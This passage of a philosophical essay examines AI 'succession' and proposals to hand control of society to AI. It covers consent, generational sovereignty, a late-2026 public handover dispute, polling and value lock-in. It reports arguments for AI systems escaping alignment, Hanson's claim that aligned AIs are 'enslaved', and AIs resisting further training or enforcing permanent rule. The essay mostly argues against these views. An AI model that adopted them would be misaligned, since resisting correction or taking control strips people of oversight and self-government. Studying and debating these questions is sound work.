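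David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, discussed this with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge and competition to prevent them from keeping that promise. He cited the English aristocracy as a historical comparison, since it owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but he also called for better institutions for forecasting and coordination.

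### Refusing alone and refusing together

Duvenaud fears that this kind of competition could lead to a future that nobody endorses. For example, two firms might each choose whether to keep humans in charge or hand management over to AI. Both owners care about profit but also prefer an economy that people still run. The table gives one owner's overall score in each case, and the other owner is in the same position.

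| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep humans in charge** | 10 | 4 |
| **Hand over to AI** | 12 | 7 |

Handing over gives each owner the higher score whatever the rival does, so both hand over and get 7. They would each have got 10 if both had kept humans in charge. If a government penalizes any firm that hands over by 4 points, the scores in the bottom row fall to 8 and 3. Keeping humans in charge is then the better choice in both columns, so both owners do it and get 10.

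Governments have solved problems of this kind before. A Victorian mill owner who stopped employing young children risked losing business to competitors who didn't, but Parliament could restrict child labour in all British mills at once. Doing this across borders is harder, because one country's penalties don't apply to another country's firms, and governments also compete for wealth and military power. Sutton's first step describes this difficulty. Countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but substitutes were available and cheating offered little advantage. A country that broke an agreement on AI might gain far more.

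People would go on ageing even if everyone agreed to stop. But AI succession, at least at the start, consists of things that people do, such as building data centres and delegating decisions, so it would not happen if everyone agreed to stop doing them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That is a serious warning, but the lack of a plan does not mean that no agreement could solve the problem.

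So premise 3 is true of humanity acting together, but much less true of any single firm or country. It may also become less true with time, because people who depend on AI systems for their income, defence and advice would find it much harder to refuse them anything, even if they all agreed to.

### If it were inevitable

Even if Sutton is right that AI succession is inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Death is inevitable too, yet people mourn the dead and take medicine to live longer. Jonas called mortality a blessing, but he also thought civilization had a duty to fight early death worldwide. If generational succession is good, that is largely because the young get their turn, and AI succession wouldn't have the same merit just because it was equally hard to avoid. Sutton's advice to treat AIs as offspring might make the prospect easier to bear, but being proud of the AIs that displace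 us wouldn't make them our children.

People would also still have much to decide if they could delay AI succession but not prevent it. A delay of ninety years would give three more generations a full turn of thirty years each. They could use that time to influence what the AIs value and to secure homes and legal protection for later generations of humans. Someone with an incurable illness faces similar decisions about treatment and her will, and her doctors keep treating her even though she will die.

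## Who consents when power passes on

Generational succession happens without anyone's consent, which is what opponents often object to in AI succession. No country holds a vote on whether people born in 2010 should replace people born in 1950, and a majority against it would change nothing. The young have no more choice than the old. They never agreed to be born, and although they can turn down an inheritance, they can't turn down a share of the national debt or a warmer climate. If succession were acceptable only with everyone's consent, no generation would ever have taken over acceptably.

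One reason generational succession doesn't need everyone's consent is that people sometimes have to hand over what others are entitled to. A lender is entitled to repayment even if the borrower is reluctant. A stranger has no such claim, so the borrower's money can pass to him as a gift only if the borrower consents. In the imaginary country where nobody ages, newcomers had a fair claim to some of the positions, so an official who stepped down would be settling something like a debt. Whether AI systems have any such claim is disputed. Unless someone shows that they do, ceding influence to them is more like making a gift, and it needs consent in a way that generational succession does not.

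### What stands in for consent

Nobody consents to generational succession as a whole, but people consent to many of its small steps. Many choose whether to have children, which gives each couple some influence over only two or three of their successors. People can also decide in a will who gets their property, within legal limits. In France, a parent with one child can leave only half of the estate to other people, and a parent with three children only a quarter.

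Elections give the old a say over particular successors. A forty-year-old who wants to be mayor needs votes from people in their seventies, who can help remove her four years later. Young people also gain responsibility gradually. A teenager drives with an instructor before driving alone, and the US Constitution sets minimum ages of 25 for the House of Representatives, 30 for the Senate and 35 for the presidency. A hospital lets a trainee surgeon close wounds before removing tumours, and it can stop training someone who keeps making mistakes. But older people can stop only individuals in this way. If a whole year of trainees performed badly, the hospital would have to teach them better or recruit elsewhere, because its surgeons would still retire.

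These arrangements divide a large transfer into millions of decisions. Most are made by people with some right to make them, and most mistakes affect few people and can be corrected. A handover to AI could copy some of this. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, before they plan on a large scale. Humans would then make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AIs for a time. Developers would also need strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming and had stable preferences. If the handover came early, a legal process like a constitutional convention should let humans take power back.

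Ceding influence to AI in steps resembles a surgeon's training, but a trained surgeon is one of many, and her colleagues can still dismiss her. Bentham's Bulldog opposes a lasting human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Without such a veto, the steps would protect people only until the last one is taken.

The same essay also suggests giving AIs political rights and letting their influence grow with their numbers. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to one million AIs, and the number of AIs doubles every year. After seven years there would be 128 million AIs, enough to outvote all the humans combined. Humans would have made only one decision, to extend the vote, and many might have seen it as a matter of fairness rather than a handover of power. A company could add a million AIs in an afternoon. Parents also create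 new voters without asking their neighbours, but a couple adds only a few in a lifetime, and each takes about eighteen years to reach voting age.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

People give actual consent when they say yes to something they understand and could have refused. In a referendum on a handover, everyone who voted for it could give actual consent. Those who voted against it would have agreed, at most, to accept the results of votes. One good reason for losers to accept a result is that they may win next time, and a permanent handover would remove that reason.

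In 1660, after a ruinous war with Sweden, nobles, clergy and townsmen meeting in Copenhagen made the Danish monarchy hereditary and left the king to decide how to govern. The nobles agreed under pressure. Absolute rule lasted until 1848, so about six generations lived under an arrangement that only some members of the first had accepted. It ended when the king gave way to public demands, which an AI that didn't depend on people might have no reason to do.

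Actual consent is easier to get when people choose their successors individually. Someone might come to prefer a longtime AI companion to any child they could have, and leave it everything they own. This takes nothing from other people's children, as long as the companion doesn't also gain a permanent share of power over those children.

Tacit consent is agreement that people show by silence or conduct. If the chair proposes holding the next meeting on Tuesday and nobody objects, the members have agreed, because they heard the proposal and could easily have said no. John Locke thought that even travelling on a country's roads counted as tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, although he can leave only by jumping into the sea. James Madison nevertheless relied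 on tacit consent to answer Thomas Jefferson's proposal that laws should expire with the generation that made them.

Using AI is more like being on Hume's ship than at the meeting. A nurse may use an AI scheduling system because her hospital requires it. Nobody has asked her whether AIs should govern, and she could lose her job if she refused to use the system. People may also go along with AI succession because they find the risks painful to think about. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that this discomfort will help spread ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Someone who stops objecting because they believe succession is inevitable has hardly consented to it.

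Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if they could consider the matter properly. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient. Bentham's Bulldog makes a related argument about values. You have a reason not to drink something you would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. Likewise, if a wiser version of you would want what morally reflective AIs want, you have a reason to want it too.

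This may be sound advice, but it doesn't supply consent. A surgeon can operate on an unconscious woman because she would presumably agree, but not on a conscious, competent woman who refuses, however sure he is that she would agree if she were wiser. Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody needs the approval of people who know nothing about cancer before deciding which treatments to develop, but each patient can still refuse the treatment.

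A better argument for overriding a refusal is that refusing might harm others. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and argues that a handover might greatly benefit billions of them for each human who lost a say. Nobody needs a slaveholder's consent to free slaves, and if humans were going to torture conscious AIs, others could rightly stop them without asking. But stopping cruelty doesn't require giving AIs control of nearly everything. Since most of these minds don't exist yet, people could also prevent their mistreatment by not creating them.

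### The children who would be passed over

Even if every adult on Earth voted, after careful thought, to hand control to AI, they would be giving away something that wasn't wholly theirs. More than two billion people are under eighteen, and they would otherwise gain a share of influence by growing up, as their parents did. An eight-year-old in 2026 can expect to vote from 2036. If adults permanently gave up control in 2035, she would never have a share in it. Her complaint doesn't depend on any theory about people not yet born, because she is already alive.

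Parents make large and sometimes irreversible decisions for their children, such as where they grow up, which languages they learn and whether they have an operation. Parents who emigrate may weaken their daughter's ties to one country, though she can grow up to have a say in another. But they can't sign away her future vote in exchange for a place at a good school. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have some rights "in trust", including rights to choices they are too young to make. A parent can violate these rights in advance by closing off the choice. A share in governing looks like a right of this kind.

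Bentham's Bulldog replies to the worry about disenfranchisement partly by noting that children already can't vote and that few people object. But that ban ends at 18, so a girl who lives to 81 can vote for 63 years. Few people would accept a lifelong ban, even if her guardians were always wiser than she was.

Her claim is strong but not absolute. Parents can agree to have a child's leg amputated if the child would otherwise die. If refusing to hand over power would leave children dead or much worse off, adults might owe it to them to agree. The AI company employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence also said such rule was much better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most. Accepting that argument requires good evidence that these are the only two options and that waiting would not avoid both.

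### Holding the world in trust

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. He called the living "temporary possessors and life-renters" and denied that they had any right to "cut off the entail". An entail kept land in a family by preventing whoever held it from selling it or leaving it to outsiders. On this view, a generation can't give the world away even if all its members agree, because it holds the world only for its lifetime.

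Burke, writing against the French revolutionaries, wanted the living to preserve much of what the dead had built, including monarchy and an established church. One can accept the duties he thought the living have to the unborn without accepting all those he thought they have to the dead. The image of a trust also leaves open who the beneficiaries are. Someone who counts future AIs among them could say that humans are keeping the property from some of its rightful heirs.

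English trust law has more precise rules for a similar problem, and they are less absolute. If all the beneficiaries of a trust are competent adults, they can agree to end it and divide the property. If some are children or not yet born, the others can't do this without a court. Since 1958, courts have been able to consent on behalf of these people, but generally only if the change would benefit them. In a case from the late 1960s, a father wanted to move two family trusts to Jersey, which would have avoided a large tax bill. The Court of Appeal refused. Lord Denning remarked that many things in life are worth more than money, and thought the children might lose more by being uprooted than they would gain.

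So trustees can sometimes give up what they hold for a child, if an independent judge finds that she would be better off. Supporters of a handover can argue that this is their case, but they would need a judge with nothing to gain. AI companies would profit, and today's adults might accept comfort for themselves at their children's expense. Bentham's Bulldog would ask the AIs themselves whether the values they endorse are objectively right, once people had good evidence that the AIs were skilled at philosophy. That is close to asking the recipient of a gift whether the giver should make it. The essay also proposes requiring leading models from several companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion. This would guard against one company's bias, but not against a bias shared by all the models.

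### The handover dispute of late 2026

Consent became a public issue after the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism and finds it plausible that aligned AIs in control might serve human interests best. He describes five versions of handover, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

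Teslo takes Alexander to favour the last version, in which people build a godlike AI, determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. This is an argument from benefit, and much depends on whose satisfaction counts, because a company's safety team could be satisfied without a farmer in Kenya having agreed to anything.

In November, Teslo replied that it was hard to see what role the consent of most of humanity played in such a plan, or what democracy would mean afterwards. She also doubted anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She treats children as a reason to resist, and addresses her warning partly to parents who would fight for their children's future.

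On 25 November, Zhou (2026) gave a more personal refusal in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, written shortly before the birth of Zhou's daughter. Zhou didn't want her swept up in someone else's design for the future, and wrote, "I do not consent." The essay mainly argues that every person and every group is a coalition of conflicting wills that no single authority could satisfy, so a permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

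Zhou also compares humanity with a family, but draws the opposite lesson from Hanson. Zhou argues that humans are right to put people first, just as parents are right to put their own children first. In this comparison, the AI is an outsider rather than one of the children. One person's refusal can't settle what everyone else may do, since nobody could have built a railway if every objector had a veto. The argument about permanent losers is stronger, because they have no later chance to undo the decision, whereas a railway's opponents can campaign to close it.

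On the same day, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken against ceding society's future to AI.

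According to Mills, supporters of a handover compare it with self-driving cars. They reason that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. But a passenger chooses to get into the car, and a city can later take such cars off its roads. Safety statistics can give people a good reason to agree to something without showing that they have agreed.

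Amodei answered within hours that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question with old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Here he disagrees with Bentham's Bulldog, who suspects that democratic participation is valuable only for the decisions it produces.

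Amodei also distinguished governing a society from completing a task. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes handing over governance but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but tasks can add up to governing. If AI systems design a country's drugs, plan its hospital budgets and draft its health laws, the minister may have little left to do except approve them. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could still vote then, but without knowing what they were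 agreeing to.

Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports a handover. But Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 company slide, which he doubts went through full corporate approval. Mills quotes the slide as describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". For the question of consent, Amodei's private opinion matters less than whether the public could stop his company if he did support a handover.

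Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but in December he argued that other opponents were avoiding the hard part. Every alternative he knows of for a world with superintelligence seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes keeping humans in control by monitoring AIs and using aligned ones to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz objects that even this would require limiting the speed of AI progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that saying a handover is not the plan does not amount to having a plan.

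If Mowshowitz is right, people would have to give or refuse their consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In a referendum held afterwards, voters would be like the man on Hume's ship, with no practical way to refuse. If he is wrong, and humans could stay in charge of such systems, there would be time to ask people about each large step.

In June, before the dispute began, Bentham's Bulldog drew the most direct comparison with children of any participant, arguing that people who accept later generations' different values might also accept reflective AIs. But later generations would take over without anyone's support, and they have a claim to do so. People's willingness to let their grandchildren decide is therefore poor evidence that they would agree to let AIs decide instead.

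### What Americans told a pollster

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo published the main results in November in *Building an unpopular world* (2026). The table is based on her summary of the questions.

| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
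| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and the other 15% were unsure. In a random sample of this size, sampling error would rarely exceed about two percentage points, so the majorities are unlikely to be due to chance. Wording could make a bigger difference. "A world run by superintelligent AI" may make people think of a tyrant, and they might feel differently about AI administrators that a parliament could dismiss. Opposition also varied in degree, since fewer than half of respondents wanted no superintelligent agents at all.

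The poll is good evidence that Americans' silence isn't tacit consent, since most of them say no when asked. Supporters of a handover could still argue that people would agree if they knew more, and most respondents probably hadn't thought about the subject for long. But the questions were about the hopeful outcomes, so fear of disaster doesn't obviously explain the answers. Teslo adds that people face that danger too, since Anthropic's head of alignment has put the chance of human extinction above 10%. She thinks it is unfair to impose something so momentous on people who have had no say in it.

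Even a favourable poll result would not have amounted to consent. Answering a poll takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. The sample also included only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, and no children. If 68% had wanted AIs to make the major decisions, the other 32% still would not have agreed to it.

A majority might reject its human successors too. If pollsters in 1926 had described the America of 2026 to a representative sample of Americans, including its divorces, half-empty churches and same-sex marriages, most might well have said they didn't want it. Few people now think that their objection would have justified preventing that future, because Americans in 2026 have as much right to run their own lives as their great-grandparents had. Today's majority against AI rule has a stronger case, at least until someone shows that AIs have a similar right to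 govern.

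## Whether the living may bind their successors

Generational sovereignty is the claim that each generation has the right to govern itself without obeying its predecessors. Americans in 2026, for example, have the right to live without the approval of Americans in 1926. This claim supports the dead-hand objection that the living wrong later people by binding them to choices they cannot undo. Hanson makes a similar complaint on behalf of AIs. If ancestors may not dictate to their descendants, perhaps developers may not dictate what AI systems will value.

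### Jefferson's nineteen years

The best-known statement of the principle is in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter Jefferson wrote from Paris in September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution. He starts from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it and enjoy what it produces but don't own it. When a man dies, his land returns to society, whose laws decide who gets it next. His son may have to pay his debts, but only because the law makes that a condition of inheriting. No such law governs relations between generations, so Jefferson concludes that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. By this reasoning, the French of 1700 had no more right to make laws for the French of 1789 than Spain had.

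To work out how long a generation's acts may last, Jefferson first imagines that everyone is born on the same day, turns 21 together and dies together 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow money for 34 years, at 22 for 33 and at 54 for only one, because none of them would be alive to repay a longer loan. But real people are born and die every day, so he sets a single term that applies from any date, the time it takes for most of the adults then alive to die.

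Jefferson takes his numbers from a table by the naturalist Buffon that lists the ages at which 23,994 people died. If that many babies were born every year and died at those ages, the country would always have 617,703 inhabitants, including 348,417 adults over 21. Each year 10,675 people would turn 21. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years. Because the number of adults stays the same, people who came of age too late to have a say would then become the majority.

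*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, another transcription of the same letter, gives Jefferson's figure as 10,675. The University of Chicago's edition prints 18,675, which can't be right, because the country would need at least 392,000 people under 21 and has only about 269,000.

The same rule would give a term of thirty years in the model country whose adults live from 21 to 81. Jefferson wanted every debt, law and constitution to lapse at the end of the term, and thought that enforcing one for longer would be using force without right.

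Debt worried Jefferson most. He imagined that the generation of Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", paid nothing for 19 years, and promised the lenders 12⅝% of the original sum every year for ever after. That rate equals 5% interest on a loan that has grown by 5% a year for 19 years, to about 2.53 times the original sum. Most of the people who spent the money would be dead before the first payment was due, and Jefferson saw no reason why their children should pay for it.

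Jefferson argued that letting later generations repeal the laws they dislike is a poor substitute for having laws expire. His reasons were that people can't assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, some of their representatives take bribes, and factions can block a change that most people want.

### Madison and Paine

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but not entirely compatible with "the course of human affairs". He argued that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. The living also enjoy improvements that the dead made, and they owe something in return. A generation may borrow to fight off an invader whose victory would have harmed its great-grandchildren too, and 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. Madison's test was that the dead should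 not charge the living more than they had done for them, and he thought few of the burdens that nations inherit would pass it.

He also had practical objections. A government that had to start again every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age and encourage factions, and it might leave the country with no government for a time. If property laws lapsed as well, land would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over who should own it next.

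Madison therefore fell back on tacit consent, and argued that Jefferson needed it too. A majority can bind the people it outvotes only if they have accepted majority rule, and someone who has just turned 21 has never expressly done so. Jefferson's plan doesn't solve this problem, because more than 200,000 people in his imaginary country would turn 21 during the 19-year life of a single law and be bound by it without having agreed to it.

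A year later, Paine gave a version of the principle in *The Rights of Man* that needed no expiry date. He was replying to Burke, who had quoted a declaration in which the Parliament of 1688 submitted the English people and their descendants for ever to William and Mary and their heirs. Paine accepted that this Parliament could act for the people of its own time, but he denied that any generation owns later ones. Even a parent's authority over a child ended at 21 in English law, so he asked how a parliament could bind everyone for ever.

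Paine allowed that old laws could still be valid. A law stays in force, he wrote, "not because it cannot be repealed, but because it is not repealed", and he took the failure to repeal it as a kind of consent. This reasoning does not justify a clause that forbids repeal, because people do not consent to a law by leaving it alone when they have no power to change it.

Paine held that the age of a law matters less than whether the living can undo it. This seems right, but Jefferson's doubts about repeal still apply, since people may have a legal power they can hardly ever use. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a rule that most Americans oppose could last a long time. Fourteen states come closer to Jefferson's plan by asking voters every ten to twenty years whether to call a state constitutional convention.

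### A place to go, or a way to decide

The philosopher Michael Otsuka is a modern defender of tacit consent. *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (Bertram, 2004) explains that Otsuka ended a 2003 book by taking up Jefferson's problem and rejecting Jefferson's solution, because a 19-year term does nothing for people who have just come of age. Otsuka thinks that living in a country can count as consent to its old laws, but only if people have a real alternative.

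Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, describes conditions under which the dead would govern the living only with their permission. Everyone would have a fair share of the world's resources, and anyone who rejected every existing state could buy a plot of land and govern it alone. Since few people would enjoy living alone like this, there would also have to be many small, self-governing towns and regions with different ways of life, and people would need enough money to move between them. A young woman who stayed in her town would then be choosing to live under its laws, including those made by people who have since died.

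No country comes close to meeting these conditions. Bertram suggests that some readers will see them as a reason to stop basing political authority on consent. But even people who reject consent as the basis can accept that an old law is easier to bear for someone who has somewhere else to go.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent could be compatible with a constitution that limits what later people may consent to. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarises his answer. A crowd can't decide anything together until it has settled how to decide. If every vote could reopen who may vote and how votes are counted, no vote would settle anything. A constitution's founders therefore give later generations a power to act together that they would otherwise lack, by making the procedure hard to change.

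The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that fixing a procedure is different from ruling out particular results. A rule about how parliament votes leaves it free to pass any law, whereas a bill of rights that judges enforce forbids some laws. He rejects the comparison that defenders of such limits draw with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Ulysses knew that he would be out of his mind later, but a later majority that disagrees with the founders may be sane. His crew also followed exact instructions, while judges have to interpret vague principles for themselves.

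Kis replies that even sane people have reason to bind themselves if one procedure is more likely than another to produce good decisions. That may justify some limits on majorities. But Holmes's argument is strongest for rules that later people need in order to decide anything, and much weaker for rules that fix their decisions in advance.

### Shaping what children will want

Laws bind people who already have opinions, but parents also influence the opinions their children form. Feinberg's idea of rights held in trust would protect much more than a child's future vote. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), he discussed Amish parents who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The US Supreme Court had sided with the parents in 1972. Feinberg thought education should equip a child to choose whichever kind of life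 suits her, not only the life her parents lead. A girl who left school at 14 could still become an Amish farmer but would find it very hard to become a doctor.

No upbringing can keep every option open, since years of violin practice leave less time for tennis. Feinberg also saw the deeper difficulty that parents can't simply defer to the adult their child will become, because how they raise her will partly shape that adult. He answered that even a small child has a temperament and some preferences of her own, and that if her parents respond to these, she can take a growing part in forming herself.

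The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared that genetic design would interfere with this process. In *The Future of Human Nature*, first published in German in 2001, he argued that a teenager can question her upbringing and reject parts of it, but she can't do the same with her genes. A woman whose parents had designed her to be musical might not feel she was the sole author of her own life. She would also never be quite their equal, because she could not have designed them. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume the child would agree.

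Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes and that a girl with perfect pitch can still refuse to practise. Habermas thought it mattered that another person, rather than chance, had chosen the genes. His stronger point is about whether the child can later challenge her parents' choices, but by that test genetic choices are not always worse than upbringing. Someone whose parents taught her from birth that doubt is a sin may find it harder to escape their influence than someone whose parents chose her height.

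### Initiating and conditioning

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with complete power over what its descendants would value. According to Smilde's summary in *C. S. Lewis*, Lewis argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others. For example, those who invent aircraft can use them to bomb their neighbours. Each generation also has some power over later ones and resists the power of earlier ones.

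If one generation learned to shape its descendants' minds however it liked, everyone born afterwards would be subject to it. Lewis placed this in the hundredth century AD, and thought the real power would belong to a few hundred planners, the conditioners. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have settled what those generations would want to do with the machines.

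Lewis thought it essential to teach children values, but he distinguished initiating the young from conditioning them. In his example, a Roman father teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is initiating the boy into a standard he thinks applies to them both, much as a grown bird teaches a young one to fly. If he doesn't believe it but finds patriotic sons useful, he may use exactly the same words, but he is conditioning the boy, much as a poultry-keeper manages chickens for purposes they know nothing about.

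This contrast depends on an objective morality, which Lewis called the Tao, that has authority over both teacher and pupil. He thought that conditioners who no longer believed in it would have no standard for deciding what kind of conscience to give people. They would have only their impulses to guide them, so nature would rule the people who thought they had conquered it.

Carlsmith takes Lewis seriously because people who expect AI to transform the world also expect that some group now living might end up in roughly the conditioners' position. Even if everyone on Earth voted, they would be few compared with the people who would live with the result. But he rejects the claim that anyone who shapes later people's values without believing in the Tao must be a tyrant. If that were true, every parent who doubted objective morality would be a tyrant for teaching a toddler to share. A toddler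 has no settled values to consult, so the parent has to instill some. And a father who loves kindness can teach it because he loves it, even if he thinks this love has purely natural causes.

Even if morality is objective, not every method of teaching it is acceptable. Carlsmith notes that Christians don't have to endorse inquisitions, even if Christianity is true. He thinks it matters whether people agree to an influence, understand what it involves and can walk away. He also thinks it matters how the influence works. He would generally welcome a thought experiment meant to change his moral views, but not someone directly rewiring his brain to change them.

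These tests seem better than Lewis's, which depends on what the teacher believes. Under his test, a sincere fanatic who never let his son hear another opinion would count as initiating him, though the boy would have little chance of answering back. But Lewis was right that a teacher who teaches a lesson he would not accept himself is treating his pupil as a tool.

### Whether AI systems have the same complaint

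Hanson's 2023 Quillette essay ran under a call to free "our artificial descendants" to adapt and choose what they will become. In it, he says that people who would allow only "aligned" AIs want them "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled".

This demand is hard to reconcile with his reason for calling AIs our descendants, which is that developers are giving them human values. An AI with no values would have no basis for choosing what to become. A child brings a temperament that her parents can respond to, whereas an untrained network usually starts as random numbers. If developers stopped trying to choose an AI's values, the AI would get them from whatever text and commercial tasks it was trained on, rather than freely forming its own.

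Carlsmith replies that choosing which mind will exist overrides nobody. His boulder example made the same point, and he now adds a machine that can produce either paperclips or joy. Suppose he can create either Alice, who loves paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and whoever he creates will get the machine. He creates Bob because he knows Bob will use it to produce joy, and Bob is glad to be alive.

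Lewis thinks Bob is less free because someone decided in advance what he would want. Carlsmith disagrees, because nobody is threatening Bob, he can think for as long as he likes, and he chooses joy because he loves it. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would pursue your present goals, you would still be just as able to quit your job or join the circus.

The example is persuasive about freedom, but it doesn't answer Habermas's worry about equality, since Bob could never have done the same to his creator. Carlsmith also describes a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself who are loyal to his regime. The dictator has brainwashed nobody, and none of the copies would complain, yet Carlsmith counts this as a possible tyranny over the future. So creating a mind differs from overriding one, but that doesn't make every design acceptable.

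He also admits that present-day AI training is a harder case. Developers adjust a network's internal numbers repeatedly, and partway through, the network may have values and not want the next adjustment. Continuing to train it would then be more like turning Alice into Bob than like creating Bob. Whether this would wrong the AI depends on whether its interests matter morally, which nobody can yet establish.

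Changing another being's values may sometimes be justified. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. You can stop him only by shooting him with a dart that permanently makes him kind, and Carlsmith thinks you may do it. But he thinks you may not use the dart to give better taste to a law-abiding neighbour who peacefully stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. By analogy, developers have a strong case for changing an AI that would otherwise kill people, particularly if they have no peaceful alternative, but a much weaker case for changing a harmless one to make it a more perfect servant. Carlsmith adds that the case of the dangerous AI is less simple than the Nazi's, because people would have created the AI.

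The dead-hand objection therefore gives AI systems less protection than Hanson wants. Nobody chooses their first values, so an AI can't reasonably complain merely because someone else chose its values. It might have a complaint if its makers prevented it from ever questioning them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that Bob would be freer if he could discover that someone had given him his values and then reject them. But an AI that could reject any of its values could also reject its objection to killing people. Parents face a milder version of this problem, and they can leave their daughter free to choose her religion and career without trying to keep her equally open to becoming a murderer.

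### How a set of values could become permanent

The dead have always needed the living to carry out their orders. The Parliament of 1688 could promise obedience for ever, but later judges, soldiers and voters had to keep the promise, and they could stop doing so. This is one reason no past generation has achieved value lock-in, which means fixing the values of the future for good.

AI could remove this dependence. An AI system does not have to age, and people or other AIs can copy it exactly. It could keep a record of its original values, check itself against them and undo any drift. AI police and soldiers might also never tire of a regime or change sides. Carlsmith mentions work on very long-lasting societies by William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky, Lukas Finnveden and others. He finds this kind of future "worryingly plausible", though far from guaranteed.

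Small changes in stability would greatly affect how long an arrangement lasts. If each generation had a one-in-ten chance of overturning an inherited arrangement, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations and only about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. If AI enforcement cut the risk to one in a thousand, it would have a 95% chance of lasting fifty generations, or about 1,500 years. Today's AI systems are nowhere near this stable, since developers replace them within months and struggle to make their values hold in unfamiliar situations. But a developer who learned to make those values hold would also remove one of the main obstacles to lock-in.

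Lock-in would bind AIs as well as people. The most obvious way to protect humans from powerful AIs is to fix the AIs' values permanently. But if those AIs also governed, they would hold every later human to their makers' beliefs at the time, including the mistaken ones. Carlsmith therefore wants civilization to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its future, and thinks the process of choosing would also have to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

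### A handover as an order to later generations

Hanson uses the rights of descendants to argue against controlling AIs, but the same rights count against giving AIs permanent control. If the adults of 2035 irreversibly handed power to AI, they would decide who governs people born in 2050 and in 2500, much as the Parliament of 1688 tried to bind all later English people to one royal line. Parliament failed because later generations could ignore its decision, but a handover to AI might succeed in binding them.

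Under Jefferson's rule, the handover in the model country would lapse after about thirty years, in 2065. Paine would not accept that later people had consented by leaving it in place, since they could not have repealed it. If AIs governed the whole Earth, people also could not move somewhere with different rulers, as Otsuka requires. Holmes's argument does little to justify the handover, because the founders he defends fix the rules so that later generations can govern themselves, and a permanent handover would end that self-government.

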